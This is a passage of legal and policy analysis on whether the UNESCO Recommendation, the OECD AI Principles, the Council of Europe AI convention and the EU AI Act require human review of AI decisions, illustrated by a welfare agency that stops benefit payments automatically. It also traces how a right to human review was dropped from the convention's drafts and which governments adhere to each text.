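Suppose the welfare agency concludes that its system makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers, and lets the system stop payments without review. The agency remains liable for every error, and its director can end the arrangement. Would this go against paragraph 36?

If the paragraph limits delegation, an agency that lets a system decide every case has probably breached it, because people may cede control "in limited contexts" and control over every case is hardly limited. Much of the Recommendation supports reading the paragraph as a limit. Under paragraph 26, the agency should justify its choice to use AI as proportionate to a legitimate aim, so efficacy alone is not enough. Paragraph 57 asks public authorities to assess whether adopting AI is appropriate at all. UNESCO also added wording to the September 2020 draft saying that AI should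 not leave any person or community "subordinated" (paragraph 14) or undermine "autonomous decision-making" (paragraph 24). These additions would make little sense if the drafters had cared only about who would be liable afterwards.

If the paragraph only assigns blame, the agency has done nothing wrong. The grammar supports this reading. "In limited contexts" describes a decision that belongs to humans, and no sentence rules out ceding control more widely. The one explicit restriction, on life and death decisions, would hardly be necessary if the rest of the paragraph already restricted delegation. The drafting history also supports this reading. In May 2020 the experts wrote that developers and users should design and use AI systems "never to replace ultimate human responsibility", which is an instruction that someone could disobey. Since September 2020 the wording has been that an AI system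 "can never replace" it, which is closer to a statement of fact. Even in paragraph 68, oversight is a means to accountability, because governments are supposed to keep their regulations consistent with human oversight so that responsibility stays with people.

On balance, paragraphs 35 and 36 are better read as assigning blame than as limiting delegation, though the Recommendation as a whole does limit it. The limits cover diagnosis and treatment, decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse, and most life-and-death decisions. In other areas, an organization can hand decisions to an AI system if it can justify using the system, remains answerable for the results and gives people someone to complain to.

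A rule about who is to blame can still limit delegation indirectly. A company that has to pay for its system's mistakes has a reason to employ people who catch them. But this only works if the mistakes cost more than the reviewers, which depends on how many victims complain. It is unlikely to work for a benefits agency, because people who have just lost their income are often in no position to bring a claim.

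## Does the Council of Europe convention require human oversight?

The text of the convention does not require human oversight. The convention is the only one of the three instruments that can bind governments, but none of its articles mentions human oversight, human review or human determination. Early drafts gave people a right to have a person review an AI system's decision, but the negotiators removed it. Amoroso (2025) argues in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* that states must provide human oversight anyway, because human rights law requires it and the convention's purpose is to apply that law to AI.

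### The four closest articles

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 has four articles that bear on human oversight:

- *Article 7* requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
- *Article 8* requires measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that fit the context and the risks.
- *Article 14* requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI.
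- *Article 15* requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" for people when an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights".

Article 8 uses "oversight" mostly in the broad, institutional sense given in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. The report mentions human oversight only at the end of its commentary on the article, where it encourages governments, but does not oblige them, to ensure that AI systems have effective oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight". Amoroso also reads Article 8 as being about supervision of AI in general, not about a person who can overrule an individual output. A government could therefore comply by having a regulator audit a welfare agency's AI system every year.

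Even that may be more than the article requires. Under the Explanatory Report, the "measures" that governments must adopt or maintain can be existing laws, or non-binding administrative circulars and guidance. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and concluded that the wording on oversight was not contentious, since it hardly changed. However, the July 2023 draft dropped a requirement, present in the drafts of June 2022 and January 2023, that AI systems be auditable.

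Article 14 requires governments to ensure that people get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and that they can complain to a competent authority. If the welfare agency wrongly stops someone's payments, an official or a judge would probably hear the complaint. But Article 14 doesn't require a human to hear it, or to review the case before the payments stop. It also covers only human rights violations, and only as far as a state's other international obligations already require a remedy.

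Article 15 is the most promising of the four, because "safeguards" could easily include review by a person. But it applies only when an AI system "significantly" affects human rights, and according to the Explanatory Report, each government decides for itself whether an impact is significant. Stoyanova criticizes this threshold because it divides harms to human rights into ordinary and significant ones. She argues that human rights law generally requires a remedy for both, and that the severity of the harm affects only how robust the procedure has to be. The Council of Europe lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations, so a government would struggle to call the loss of someone's whole income insignificant, though it could more easily say that of a small deduction.

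The safeguards must also be "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law". The drafters explain that the aim is to keep existing safeguards available and effective when AI is involved. The requirements of Article 15 therefore vary from country to country. In the European Union, as Stoyanova points out, data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, so Article 15 gives EU governments a further reason to make that protection work for AI. Nothing in the wording of Article 15 requires a government to create such a protection if its law has none.

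Under Article 15(2), governments "shall seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human, "as appropriate for the context". This could help someone who wants to object, but a claimant who learns that the agency's adviser is a chatbot has no right under the convention to talk to a person instead.

### How human review disappeared

The convention began with a feasibility study that an ad hoc Council of Europe committee published in December 2020. According to Amoroso, the committee named "sufficient human control and oversight" among the essential principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. Stoyanova points to the study's passage on dignity, where the committee held that people should in principle be able to refuse a decision made or informed by AI if it could significantly affect their lives.

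The committee also considered proposing a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves governments to work out the details. The committee saw three reasons to choose this form: detailed obligations might be premature, more states might be willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The choice explains some of the vagueness of the final text, but not the loss of human review, which the first drafts of the framework convention still included.

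In December 2021 the committee's final paper called for a mandatory right to human review of decisions that public bodies take with AI. It described this as a minimum, and added a duty on public authorities to provide adequate review. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of government representatives, then negotiated the treaty. Its drafts changed as follows:

| Draft | Human review of a decision | Option of dealing with a person | When review or other safeguards apply |
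|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | A right | Yes, "where appropriate" | An AI system takes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, other legal rights or interests |
| January 2023 | A right | Yes, "where appropriate" | The same, but only for human rights and fundamental freedoms |
| July 2023 | Not mentioned | Yes, "where appropriate" | Much the same |
| December 2023 | Only an opening phrase about its importance | Not mentioned | Much the same, but still under negotiation |
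| Final text, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | An AI system "significantly impacts" the enjoyment of human rights |

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022) had the strongest provisions. People would have had a right to know that an AI system was involved in a decision about them, and "a right to human review of such decisions". Public bodies would have had to train the people who operated their AI systems, including in what the systems could not do. Even under this draft, domestic law would have governed how people exercised the right, and a state could have restricted it where necessary and proportionate, for example to protect national security or the country's economic well-being.

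The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) kept the right but no longer extended it to decisions that affected only "legal rights and interests". For example, if a welfare agency's system miscalculates a payment by a few euros, it affects a legal entitlement, but it would be hard to show that it affects a human right.

Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replaced the right to review with the phrase about effective "guarantees, safeguards and rights" that survives in Article 15. An asterisk marks the provision as a proposal that the Chair had drafted with the secretariat after a first reading and that the committee had not yet discussed. Governments had therefore not agreed to the first published text without the right. Presumably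 the Chair was responding to governments' comments during the reading, but no public record confirms this.

Stoyanova's comparison of the drafts suggests that the negotiators removed human review along with other rights. The first two drafts defined an "artificial intelligence subject" as a person or organization whose rights are affected by the use of an AI system, and gave these subjects specific rights, such as access to records. The July draft dropped the term and most of the associated rights. The negotiators may therefore have been retreating from individual rights in general rather than from human review in particular.

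Human review returned briefly in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December, after the second reading. The article on safeguards began "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]". Square brackets mark wording not yet agreed. Amoroso describes the whole reference as bracketed, but in the published draft only the word "oversight" is. An opening phrase like this imposes no duty, though it would have given courts a good reason to read "safeguards" as including human review. The December draft no longer included the option of dealing with a person, which the July draft had kept.

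The third and final reading also removed the opening phrase and changed the condition for safeguards. The final text no longer requires a decision, so it can cover an AI system that harms people's rights without deciding anything about them, such as one that watches a crowd. But the impact must now be significant.

Two Council of Europe bodies tried to restore human review to the draft convention. As the talks neared their end in March 2024, the Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent office within the organization, called for an explicit safeguard of the right to human review of automated decisions. In April the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, unanimously urged the Committee of Ministers to add a reference to human review to Article 15. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the convention in May without that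 reference.

### Who wanted it out?

The clearest objection on record came from Japan, which took part in the talks as an observer. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists provisions that Japan considered "too ambitious" and doubted could work in practice. They include the right to human review and the option of dealing with a person, as well as the proposed bans on certain uses of AI and the provisions on national supervisory authorities. Türkiye, a member state, complained instead that the draft was too high-level for a binding treaty and wanted more of the detail from the preparatory work.

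Many accounts blame the United States for the weakening of what became Article 15, based on indirect evidence. Amoroso, relying on a report by the news outlet Euractiv, writes that non-member states insisted on the weakening and that the United States reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics Amoroso cites see the weakening as part of a bargain to secure the signatures of the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, all of which later signed.

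The negotiators worked out the difficult passages in a closed drafting group. In its news item *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the civil liberties group Statewatch blamed the United States for the exclusion of civil society organizations. It relied on a Euractiv report that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also claimed that the Council of Europe's secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the proposal for a closed group as if the committee had approved it. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, however, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part in the negotiations as observers. Both accounts could be true if the observers attended the full committee but not the drafting group.

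Amoroso considers the closed meetings a departure from the Council of Europe's usual practice. Stoyanova disagrees, at least about keeping governments' positions secret. In 1965 the Parliamentary Assembly asked for the preparatory documents of Council of Europe treaties to be made public. The Committee of Ministers refused, and agreed instead to start publishing explanatory reports, which would explain each treaty without revealing who had argued for what. When Stoyanova asked in 2025 for the governments' positions on the AI convention, the secretariat replied that they were not publicly accessible.

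States outside Europe probably contributed a lot to the change, given Japan's written objection and the Council of Europe's interest in a treaty with global reach. The public record doesn't show how much each state contributed, or whether some European governments were glad to let others object.

### What the drafters recommend instead

Human review did survive in paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report, which comments on Article 15. When an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the drafters write, effective safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight". They then describe what it involves:

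- People review the decision, either before it takes effect or afterwards.
- Where appropriate, the AI system has built-in limits that it cannot override and responds to its human operator.
- Also where appropriate, the people who carry out the oversight have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

The condition about decisions that an AI system takes or substantially informs comes from the earlier drafts, including those with a right to human review, not from the final Article 15. Perhaps the commentary was a compromise for governments that wanted to keep human review in the treaty.

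For the welfare agency, a built-in limit might be a daily cap on how many payments the system can stop, which only a manager can raise. The cap would limit the harm from a malfunction, but a claimant whose payment was stopped would still need someone to review the decision. Paragraph 103 allows that review to come afterwards, so a family could lose several weeks' income before anyone looked at the file.

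The requirement of authority addresses part of the caseworker's problem, because a caseworker whose manager questions every refusal has little authority, even if the job description grants it. But the paragraph doesn't cover the ninety-second limit. Amoroso notes that the drafters left out organizational conditions of this kind. Time pressure, deference to superiors and a habit of recording and punishing human mistakes can all discourage people from overruling an AI system, until they approve its output without really reviewing it. Amoroso would also train reviewers in the ways a system is known to fail, and design its interface so that accepting the output is not the easiest option.

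### How much legal weight does the commentary have?

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Context can include an agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty, or a related document that some of them made and the others accepted. Article 32 allows supplementary material, such as records of the negotiations, only to confirm a meaning or to settle one that is otherwise ambiguous, obscure or plainly unreasonable.

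Amoroso considers whether the Explanatory Report might be part of the context under Article 31, which would give it more weight. Government experts prepared it, no state seems to have objected, and leading commentators on the Vienna Convention accept that such reports can qualify. But the report opens by stating that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation". By contrast, the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's 2018 data protection protocol, making that report part of the context. Amoroso concludes that the report on the AI convention is only supplementary material under Article 32. Stoyanova accepts that this classification is possible but thinks the report can also count as context.

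Their disagreement makes little difference to human oversight. Even if paragraph 103 were fully authoritative, the word "should" would make human oversight a recommendation, and "for instance" would make it an example. Amoroso reads the paragraph the same way. It shows that the drafters prefer human oversight as a safeguard under Article 15, and they name no other there, but a government may choose a different one.

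Earlier drafts, like the commentary, are supplementary material under Article 32, and they weaken the argument that the convention contains a duty of human review. They show that the negotiators had an explicit right in the text, deleted it and did not restore it when asked. It would be odd to use the commentary to reinstate that right.

The deletion shows that governments did not want a general right to human review, but the convention can still be read to require review where nothing else would work, because Article 15 has a binding requirement that the safeguards be "effective". Suppose the welfare agency gives claimants an automated appeal that repeats the mistakes of the system that stopped their payments. The government would have to replace it with something effective, and a human reviewer might be the only realistic choice. On this reading, someone has to show in each case that the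 alternatives have failed.

### Does human rights law require it anyway?

Amoroso accepts that the text of the convention contains no duty of human oversight and looks for one in human rights law. States must not only avoid violating human rights themselves but also take steps to protect people from violations. Lawyers call these duties positive obligations. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems that take or substantially inform decisions about people's rights create foreseeable risks of violating them.
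2. States have a positive obligation to regulate so as to minimize foreseeable risks to human rights.
3. Human oversight reduces the risks from AI systems.
4. No technical safeguard can replace it, at least for now.
5. Therefore states have a positive obligation to require human oversight.

The easiest step to accept is that the risk is foreseeable. Amoroso points out that AI systems misread context, make up information and can be fooled by small, deliberate changes to their input. Governments that use AI for welfare, asylum or policing can hardly claim that they could not foresee these failures. But the risk varies a great deal between systems, so this premise supports a duty for only some uses of AI.

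**The duty to regulate.** The European Court of Human Rights, which rules on complaints against Council of Europe members, has consistently held that states must have effective rules to limit foreseeable risks. The principle grew out of cases about dangerous industries and environmental hazards, and Amoroso sees no reason why it should not extend to AI. This seems right, but Amoroso also says that regulators must take the "most efficient" measures, which is more than the law clearly demands. Stoyanova explains that a state may know of a risk, be able to reduce it and still not be in breach, because the Court also asks whether it would have been reasonable to act. For example, the measure might conflict with other legitimate interests. States also have some freedom to choose how they regulate. A court could easily find that a state needed *some* effective safeguard against wrongly stopping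 people's benefits without requiring that safeguard to be a caseworker.

The Court had not tested the argument either when Stoyanova wrote in 2025. It had not yet decided a case about harm from an AI system, and the nearest judgments concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition. National courts had gone further, and Stoyanova cites a Dutch case about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. The Court also has no power over Japan, Canada or the United States. Amoroso notes that other human rights bodies take a similar view of positive obligations, but their power to hold a government to it depends on which treaties and courts that government has accepted. The convention applies each state's existing obligations, so the duty could be stronger for some parties than for others.

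Amoroso argues that people and AI systems fail in different ways, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes, though Amoroso also acknowledges human bias, fatigue and bad faith. That alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because reviewers can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. Whether they do depends on what they have the power to change.

Suppose the welfare agency's system proposes to stop 1,000 payments a month, 50 of them wrongly. If the caseworkers can only cancel a proposed stop, they cannot add to the 50, however careless they are. They may let some fraudulent claims through, but that does not violate a claimant's rights. The premise therefore holds here, although the improvement may be tiny. If the caseworkers can also stop payments that the system would have left alone, they can make wrongful stops of their own, and the total could rise above 50. The same applies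 to a judge who can shorten or lengthen the sentence an AI system recommends.

Even if caseworkers can only cancel stops, their power can do harm indirectly. They might cancel stops mostly for people like themselves, which would reduce the number of wrongful stops but introduce discrimination. Managers might also rely on caseworkers to catch mistakes and let the system propose stops on weaker evidence. If wrongful proposals then doubled to 100, caseworkers would have to catch half of them to bring wrongful stops back down to the original 50.

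The convention's drafters knew that reviewers can fail. The Explanatory Report lists several sources of bias, including people's unjustified trust in machines, which leads them to validate outputs "without questioning them". Amoroso makes a similar point about rubber-stamping. If the benefit of review depends on reviewers having time, training and real authority, the argument supports a duty to provide review under those conditions, and a state would not meet that duty merely by requiring a signature on every file.

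The weakest premise is that only people can oversee AI systems. Amoroso relies on what computer scientists call the "semantic gap", the idea that AI systems find statistical patterns but do not understand what their inputs and outputs mean. On this view, an AI system that checks its own work, or another system's, would have the same limitation. Whether AI systems understand anything is disputed. The argument would not need that claim if people caught some mistakes that AI systems miss. But this weaker version would show only that people are useful now, since a better system might catch the same mistakes next year.

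The premise also compares human oversight only with technical safeguards, but a government has other options. It could require the agency to keep paying until an appeal is over, which would protect a family from losing its home more reliably than a ninety-second review. It could also order regular audits to look for patterns of error. People would still have to hear the appeals and read the audits, but they would not check each decision, and much of their work would be institutional oversight.

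The argument is therefore persuasive for some decisions but not as a general rule. It is strongest where a mistake would be grave, the person affected could not easily appeal in time, and the relevant facts are hard to put into a database, as in a decision to deport someone who fears torture. The argument is weak for large numbers of small, reversible decisions.

### What the convention would add to such a duty

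If human rights law requires human oversight, the convention repeats the requirement in general terms. Under Article 4, states must take measures to keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations. Amoroso also relies on Article 16, which requires states to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems and seek to ensure that harmful effects are "adequately addressed". A state that breached its duty of human oversight under human rights law would then probably breach the convention too.

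However, the convention cannot create a duty of human oversight if human rights law does not already contain one. According to the Explanatory Report, no provision is meant to create new human rights or human rights obligations. Article 16 leaves governments to decide which measures are adequate, and Article 22 allows but does not oblige them to protect people more than the convention requires.

Article 7, on dignity and autonomy, is another possible basis for human review. Stoyanova suggests that in certain contexts these principles could support a right not to deal with an AI system, or not to be subject to its decisions. Unlike Amoroso's argument, this one does not depend on people making fewer mistakes than AI systems. The duty Amoroso describes holds only while human judgment adds something that machines cannot, so it would lapse if AI systems became good enough. An argument from dignity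 better fits the human-authority norm, which is supposed to hold whatever AI systems can do.

The argument from Article 7 is strained, though, as an interpretation of the present convention. The drafters write in the Explanatory Report that autonomy requires people to have "control over the use and impact" of AI in their lives. But as Stoyanova acknowledges, they do not mention a right to refuse an AI system's decision, and the negotiators had already removed the option of dealing with a person instead. Such a right would also help only the people who knew about it and used it.

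## Which of the three texts is the most specific?

UNESCO's Recommendation is the most specific of the three texts about which decisions people should make themselves. The Explanatory Report to the Council of Europe convention is more specific about what a human reviewer needs, but it is only a commentary, and the convention itself never mentions human oversight. The OECD AI Principles specify neither.

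The convention and its Explanatory Report have separate columns in this table because only the convention binds governments, while nearly all the detail is in the report.

| Question | OECD Principles (2024) | UNESCO Recommendation | Convention | Explanatory Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Those who build or run AI systems; governments promote the principles | Mostly governments; companies and public bodies handle complaints | Governments | Governments, which may rely on existing laws or guidance |
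| Which decisions? | None named | Those that are hard to reverse or a matter of life and death; diagnosis and treatment; on request, any that affect someone's rights | None named; safeguards apply where AI "significantly impacts" human rights | Those that affect human rights and that an AI system takes or substantially informs |
| What must the person be able to do? | Not stated | Take the final decision, or correct it after a complaint | Not stated | Review the decision and, where appropriate, control the system |
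| When? | Not stated | At the point of decision, or after a complaint | Not stated | Before or after the decision |
| What competence? | Not stated | None, beyond being "able to review and correct" | None for reviewers; governments promote skills for people who manage AI risks | "Competence, training and authority", where appropriate |
| What exceptions? | None listed, but safeguards only need to be "appropriate to the context" | "As a rule" for life-and-death decisions | National defence, national security, most research before release | None specific to human oversight |
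| Which verb? | "Should" | "Should" | "Shall" | "Should, for instance" |

The Council of Europe convention uses "shall" but does not list safeguards. Its explanatory report is more detailed, but it mentions a competent reviewer only as an example.

The convention is much more exact about where its duties end. It applies to public authorities and to private contractors acting for them, so a welfare agency can't avoid it by outsourcing the work. For other private companies, a government can choose between the convention's own rules and "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. The convention excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. The OECD and UNESCO list no such exceptions to their provisions on oversight, probably because a government that dislikes a voluntary provision can ignore it.

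The UNESCO Recommendation and the Explanatory Report each contain about half of a usable rule. The Recommendation calls for a human to take decisions that are hard to reverse, but it doesn't call for that person to be trained. The Explanatory Report calls for training and authority but covers every decision that affects human rights, from a deportation to a cut in benefits. A legislator could combine the two by requiring a trained official with real authority to take any decision that is hard to reverse. None of the three organizations has adopted such a rule.

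### Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a yardstick

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, has a whole article on human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as of July 2026, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to:

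- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Even this list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

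Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

As of December 2026, these obligations do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An agency that installs its system before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly.

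### An official who approves in seconds

Suppose a welfare agency's AI system recommends stopping a person's benefit, and an official approves the recommendation within seconds, without opening the file.

Under the OECD Principles, the agency should have safeguards "such as" a capacity for human oversight. The agency can argue that it has this capacity because the official could have refused. A critic could reply that a few seconds' attention is not appropriate to a decision about someone's whole income. Both readings are reasonable because the OECD does not specify how much time, information and training the official needs. The agency should also give the claimant enough information to challenge the system's output. This recommendation is a little firmer than the one on explaining the system's data and logic, which applies only "where feasible and useful".

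Under UNESCO's Recommendation, a person should take the final decision if stopping the benefit would be hard to reverse, though the official's click arguably counts as that decision. Paragraph 38 is more useful to the claimant, because under it the agency should disclose the algorithm's role, give reasons and have a member of staff who can correct the decision. Unless the effects are temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, UNESCO also recommends giving a meaningful explanation with the decision, so the claimant should not have to ask for one. But the official who approved the stop could also be the one who hears the complaint, and could deal with it just as quickly.

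The convention is the only one of the three texts that can place legal duties on the government here. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the government must ensure that the claimant can complain to a competent authority and has enough information to contest the decision. The duty to provide that information applies only if the system at least "substantially informed" the decision, and the Explanatory Report leaves each government to define that phrase. A hurried review by the official makes it easier for the claimant to show that the duty applies, because it weakens any argument the agency might make that the official decides and the system only advises.

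It is harder to show that the hurried review itself breaches the convention. The official may have all the competence, training and authority the report recommends and still not read the file. The best argument against the agency is that Article 15 requires safeguards to be "effective", and a review that never catches a mistake is hardly effective.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would settle more. An inspector could check whether the official can interpret the recommendation and whether the software has a way to reject it. If the only button on the screen were "approve", the provider would very likely be in breach. The agency could not avoid the rules by arguing that a person makes the decision, because the European Commission counts a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk. (Its examples appear to come from the *Draft Guidelines on the classification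 of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), so they may not be final.)

Yet even Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review. It requires that the official be able to override the system, but doesn't require them to consider each case. A claimant could argue that an official with a few seconds per case lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but that phrase is vague too.

### An AI agent that handles the whole case

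Now suppose an AI agent carries out the whole procedure. It collects the records, decides that the person no longer qualifies, sends the letter and stops the payment, and no official sees the case.

This makes little difference under the OECD Principles. The agency loses its most obvious example of human oversight, but it can point to another safeguard, such as a manager who watches the error rate and can shut the agent down. It should still give the claimant the information needed to challenge the result.

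Whether the decision to stop the benefit can be reversed matters most under UNESCO's Recommendation. If it is hard to reverse, the agency has plainly departed from paragraph 26, because no person made the final determination. Even a reader who thought the official's click was enough would have to agree. If it is easy to reverse, the agency may be able to justify using the agent, but it still needs a staff member who can correct the decision. If the agent imitates a person when it talks to the claimant, the claimant should also be able to refuse the interaction and ask for a human.

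Under the convention, the agency can no longer argue that the system merely advised an official. If the claimant deals with the agent directly, the government must also seek to ensure that the claimant knows the agent is not a person. But the convention doesn't require an official to look at the case. The Explanatory Report doesn't rule out using the agent either, since the human review it recommends can come after the decision.

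Article 14 would not prohibit the agent either. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that generates the decision on social benefits by itself, and high-risk systems are legal if they meet the requirements. Someone would have to be able to monitor the agent, stop it and reverse its output in any particular case, but nobody would have to examine every case. EU legislators required people to confirm each output for biometric identification, but not for welfare. However, EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions.

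Where stopping a benefit is hard to reverse, UNESCO's voluntary text sets a stricter standard for the agent than the much more detailed Article 14. Paragraph 26 addresses what people should do, whereas Article 14 is precise about what they must be able to do.

### Does precision cost support?

One argument for vague wording is that more governments can agree to it. In the Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe justifies the convention's flexibility partly by pointing to differences between the negotiating states' legal systems. Almost any government can claim to have "effective procedural guarantees" already, whereas a right to human review would probably have required some states to pass new laws. According to Amoroso, the United States reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions, and critics think the wording was weakened to get signatures from outside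 Europe. They may be right, but nobody knows which of those states would have refused to sign a stronger text.

UNESCO's experience suggests that a precise text can also win wide support. Its General Conference adopted fairly precise clauses on medical decisions and on decisions that are hard to reverse, presumably because the Recommendation is voluntary. The EU AI Act is both binding and detailed, but it applies in only 27 states, which already share a legislature and a court. These examples suggest that negotiators of a text on human oversight usually have to give up at least one of wide support, precision and binding force.

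By that logic, the OECD could have been more precise, since its Principles are not binding. But it had another reason to keep the wording general, which was to make the Principles last longer. The OECD's *AI principles* page describes them as guidance "designed to stand the test of time". UNESCO declined to give a single definition of AI for the same reason, since any definition would have to change with the technology.

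The EU's experience supports this argument. Its list of prohibited AI practices began to apply in February 2025. By July 2026 legislators had to add systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, because such tools had spread since they wrote the list. But the OECD also revised its text twice in five years, so general wording doesn't guarantee that a text will stay current.

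A norm of human authority that is supposed to hold whatever AI systems can do needs some wording that people can't quietly reinterpret. Wording can last because its meaning can change, so durability isn't always an advantage. "Consistent with the state of the art" will still fit in 2035, whatever AI developers are doing by then. UNESCO's clause on diagnosis will come under pressure if AI systems become clearly better than doctors, and keeping it might then lead to avoidable deaths. But a government that wanted to abandon it would have to admit that it was doing so.

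The main argument for precise wording is that it allows other people to identify violations. If an agency lets an AI agent take decisions that are hard to reverse, a claimant, a journalist or another government can quote paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation and show that no human made the final determination. Under the OECD Principles, they could only disagree with the agency about what is appropriate. Precise wording also helps organizations that want to comply. An agency can write into a contract that staff must be able to correct every decision, but "appropriate to the context" is hard to turn into a contract term.

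However, a precise rule can be easier to satisfy on paper. If the convention required an official to approve every decision to stop someone's benefits, an official who approved each one in seconds would comply. The requirement that safeguards be "effective" is harder to get around. This is probably the best defence of the convention's wording, but it holds only if someone other than the government has the authority to decide what counts as effective.

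Precision also takes a lot of work. According to the European Commission, Europe's standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would set out what companies should do and what authorities should check. The European Union gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Even a rule as detailed as Article 14 seems not to have been detailed enough for companies to apply with confidence. The Council of Europe would struggle to provide that much detail for every use of AI in dozens of legal systems.

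A text can be precise about a few grave decisions and general about the rest, as UNESCO's is. The convention could still become more specific in the same way. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the governments that join can jointly recommend how to interpret it. They could recommend, for example, that a safeguard is effective only if someone who has read a family's file makes the decision before the family loses its income.

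## Which governments have committed themselves to each text?

As of early December 2026, the OECD AI Principles probably have 48 adherents (47 states and the European Union). All 193 states that belonged to UNESCO in November 2021 nominally support its Recommendation. Twenty states and the EU have signed the Council of Europe convention, but only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified it, so it is not yet in force. None of the three texts has clear support from both the United States and China. Their closest thing to a shared commitment is the G20 AI Principles of 2019.

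### The OECD's adherents

Forty-two countries committed to the OECD Principles in May 2019, the 36 OECD members at the time and six others. By December 2023 the OECD had 38 members, and in its implementation report the OECD (2024) listed eight other adherents: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. When the OECD (2024) announced the revised text in May 2024, it counted 47 adherents, including the EU.

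The current number of adherents is slightly uncertain. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in July 2026, but Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia had joined in June 2025 and was one of ten adherents from outside the OECD. If the other nine are the eight states above and the EU, the total is 48, and the OECD has probably not updated its page.

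OECD members adhered to the Recommendation without a separate step, because their own Council adopted it. Any other government may join, but has to decide to do so. Non-members' decisions are therefore better evidence of the text's wider appeal. Only five more states have joined since the launch, or about one every 18 months. Adoption has not sped up as it would in a norm cascade.

Joining is also weak evidence of a government's values. The HR Policy Association's *OECD Releases Recommendations for Responsible Stewardship of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice for employers, described the Principles as meant for OECD members and "other nations that share democratic ideals". Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, has accepted the text, which calls for respect for democratic values. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's view that states often adopt norms to look legitimate.

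The United States has adhered to the OECD AI Principles since their adoption in 2019, when the first Trump administration endorsed them. It was still a member under President Biden when the OECD Council revised them in 2024, and it remains one now. China has never adhered, although the rules allow it to.

### China, India and the G20

G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which are drawn from the OECD text, at their Osaka summit in June 2019. Five states that were G20 members at the time still do not adhere to the OECD Principles: China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa.

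It is unclear how much those five promised. In the background note to its Recommendation, the OECD writes that G20 leaders "welcomed" the principles, but on its history page it writes that they "endorsed" them. A government can welcome a text without committing to act on it. Adherence at least carries a political commitment, and an OECD committee reports on progress, whereas the G20 has no permanent secretariat.

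The G20 leaders acted on the OECD text as it stood in 2019. The override clause added in 2024 applies to the OECD's adherents but does not commit China or India.

India is also linked to the OECD text through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that it chaired in July 2024, when GPAI and the OECD joined forces to put the Principles into practice. GPAI had 46 member countries after Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, which is close to the number of adherents to the Principles, but the lists differ. India, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI but do not appear among the known adherents, while Egypt and Peru adhere to the Principles but are not in GPAI. India is therefore helping to implement principles that it has not formally accepted. China is on neither list.

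### UNESCO's consensus, and the state that was missing

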